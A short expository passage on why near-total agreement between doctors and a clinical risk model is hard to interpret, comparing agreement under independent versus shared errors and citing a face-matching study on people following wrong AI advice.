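Near-total agreement between doctors and the model is especially hard to interpret because it can occur even when doctors don't see the model's score. With the earlier error rates of 10% for the model and 12% for doctors, they would agree on about 80% of patients if their errors were independent. If doctors made all the model's mistakes plus a few of their own, they would agree on about 98%.

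Some overlap of this kind occurs. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants' first decisions matched the AI's in about 26% of the cases where it was wrong. So 98% agreement on the ward might come from doctors who examine every patient carefully. The owner should still act on that figure, because doctors who make the same mistakes as the model can't catch them.
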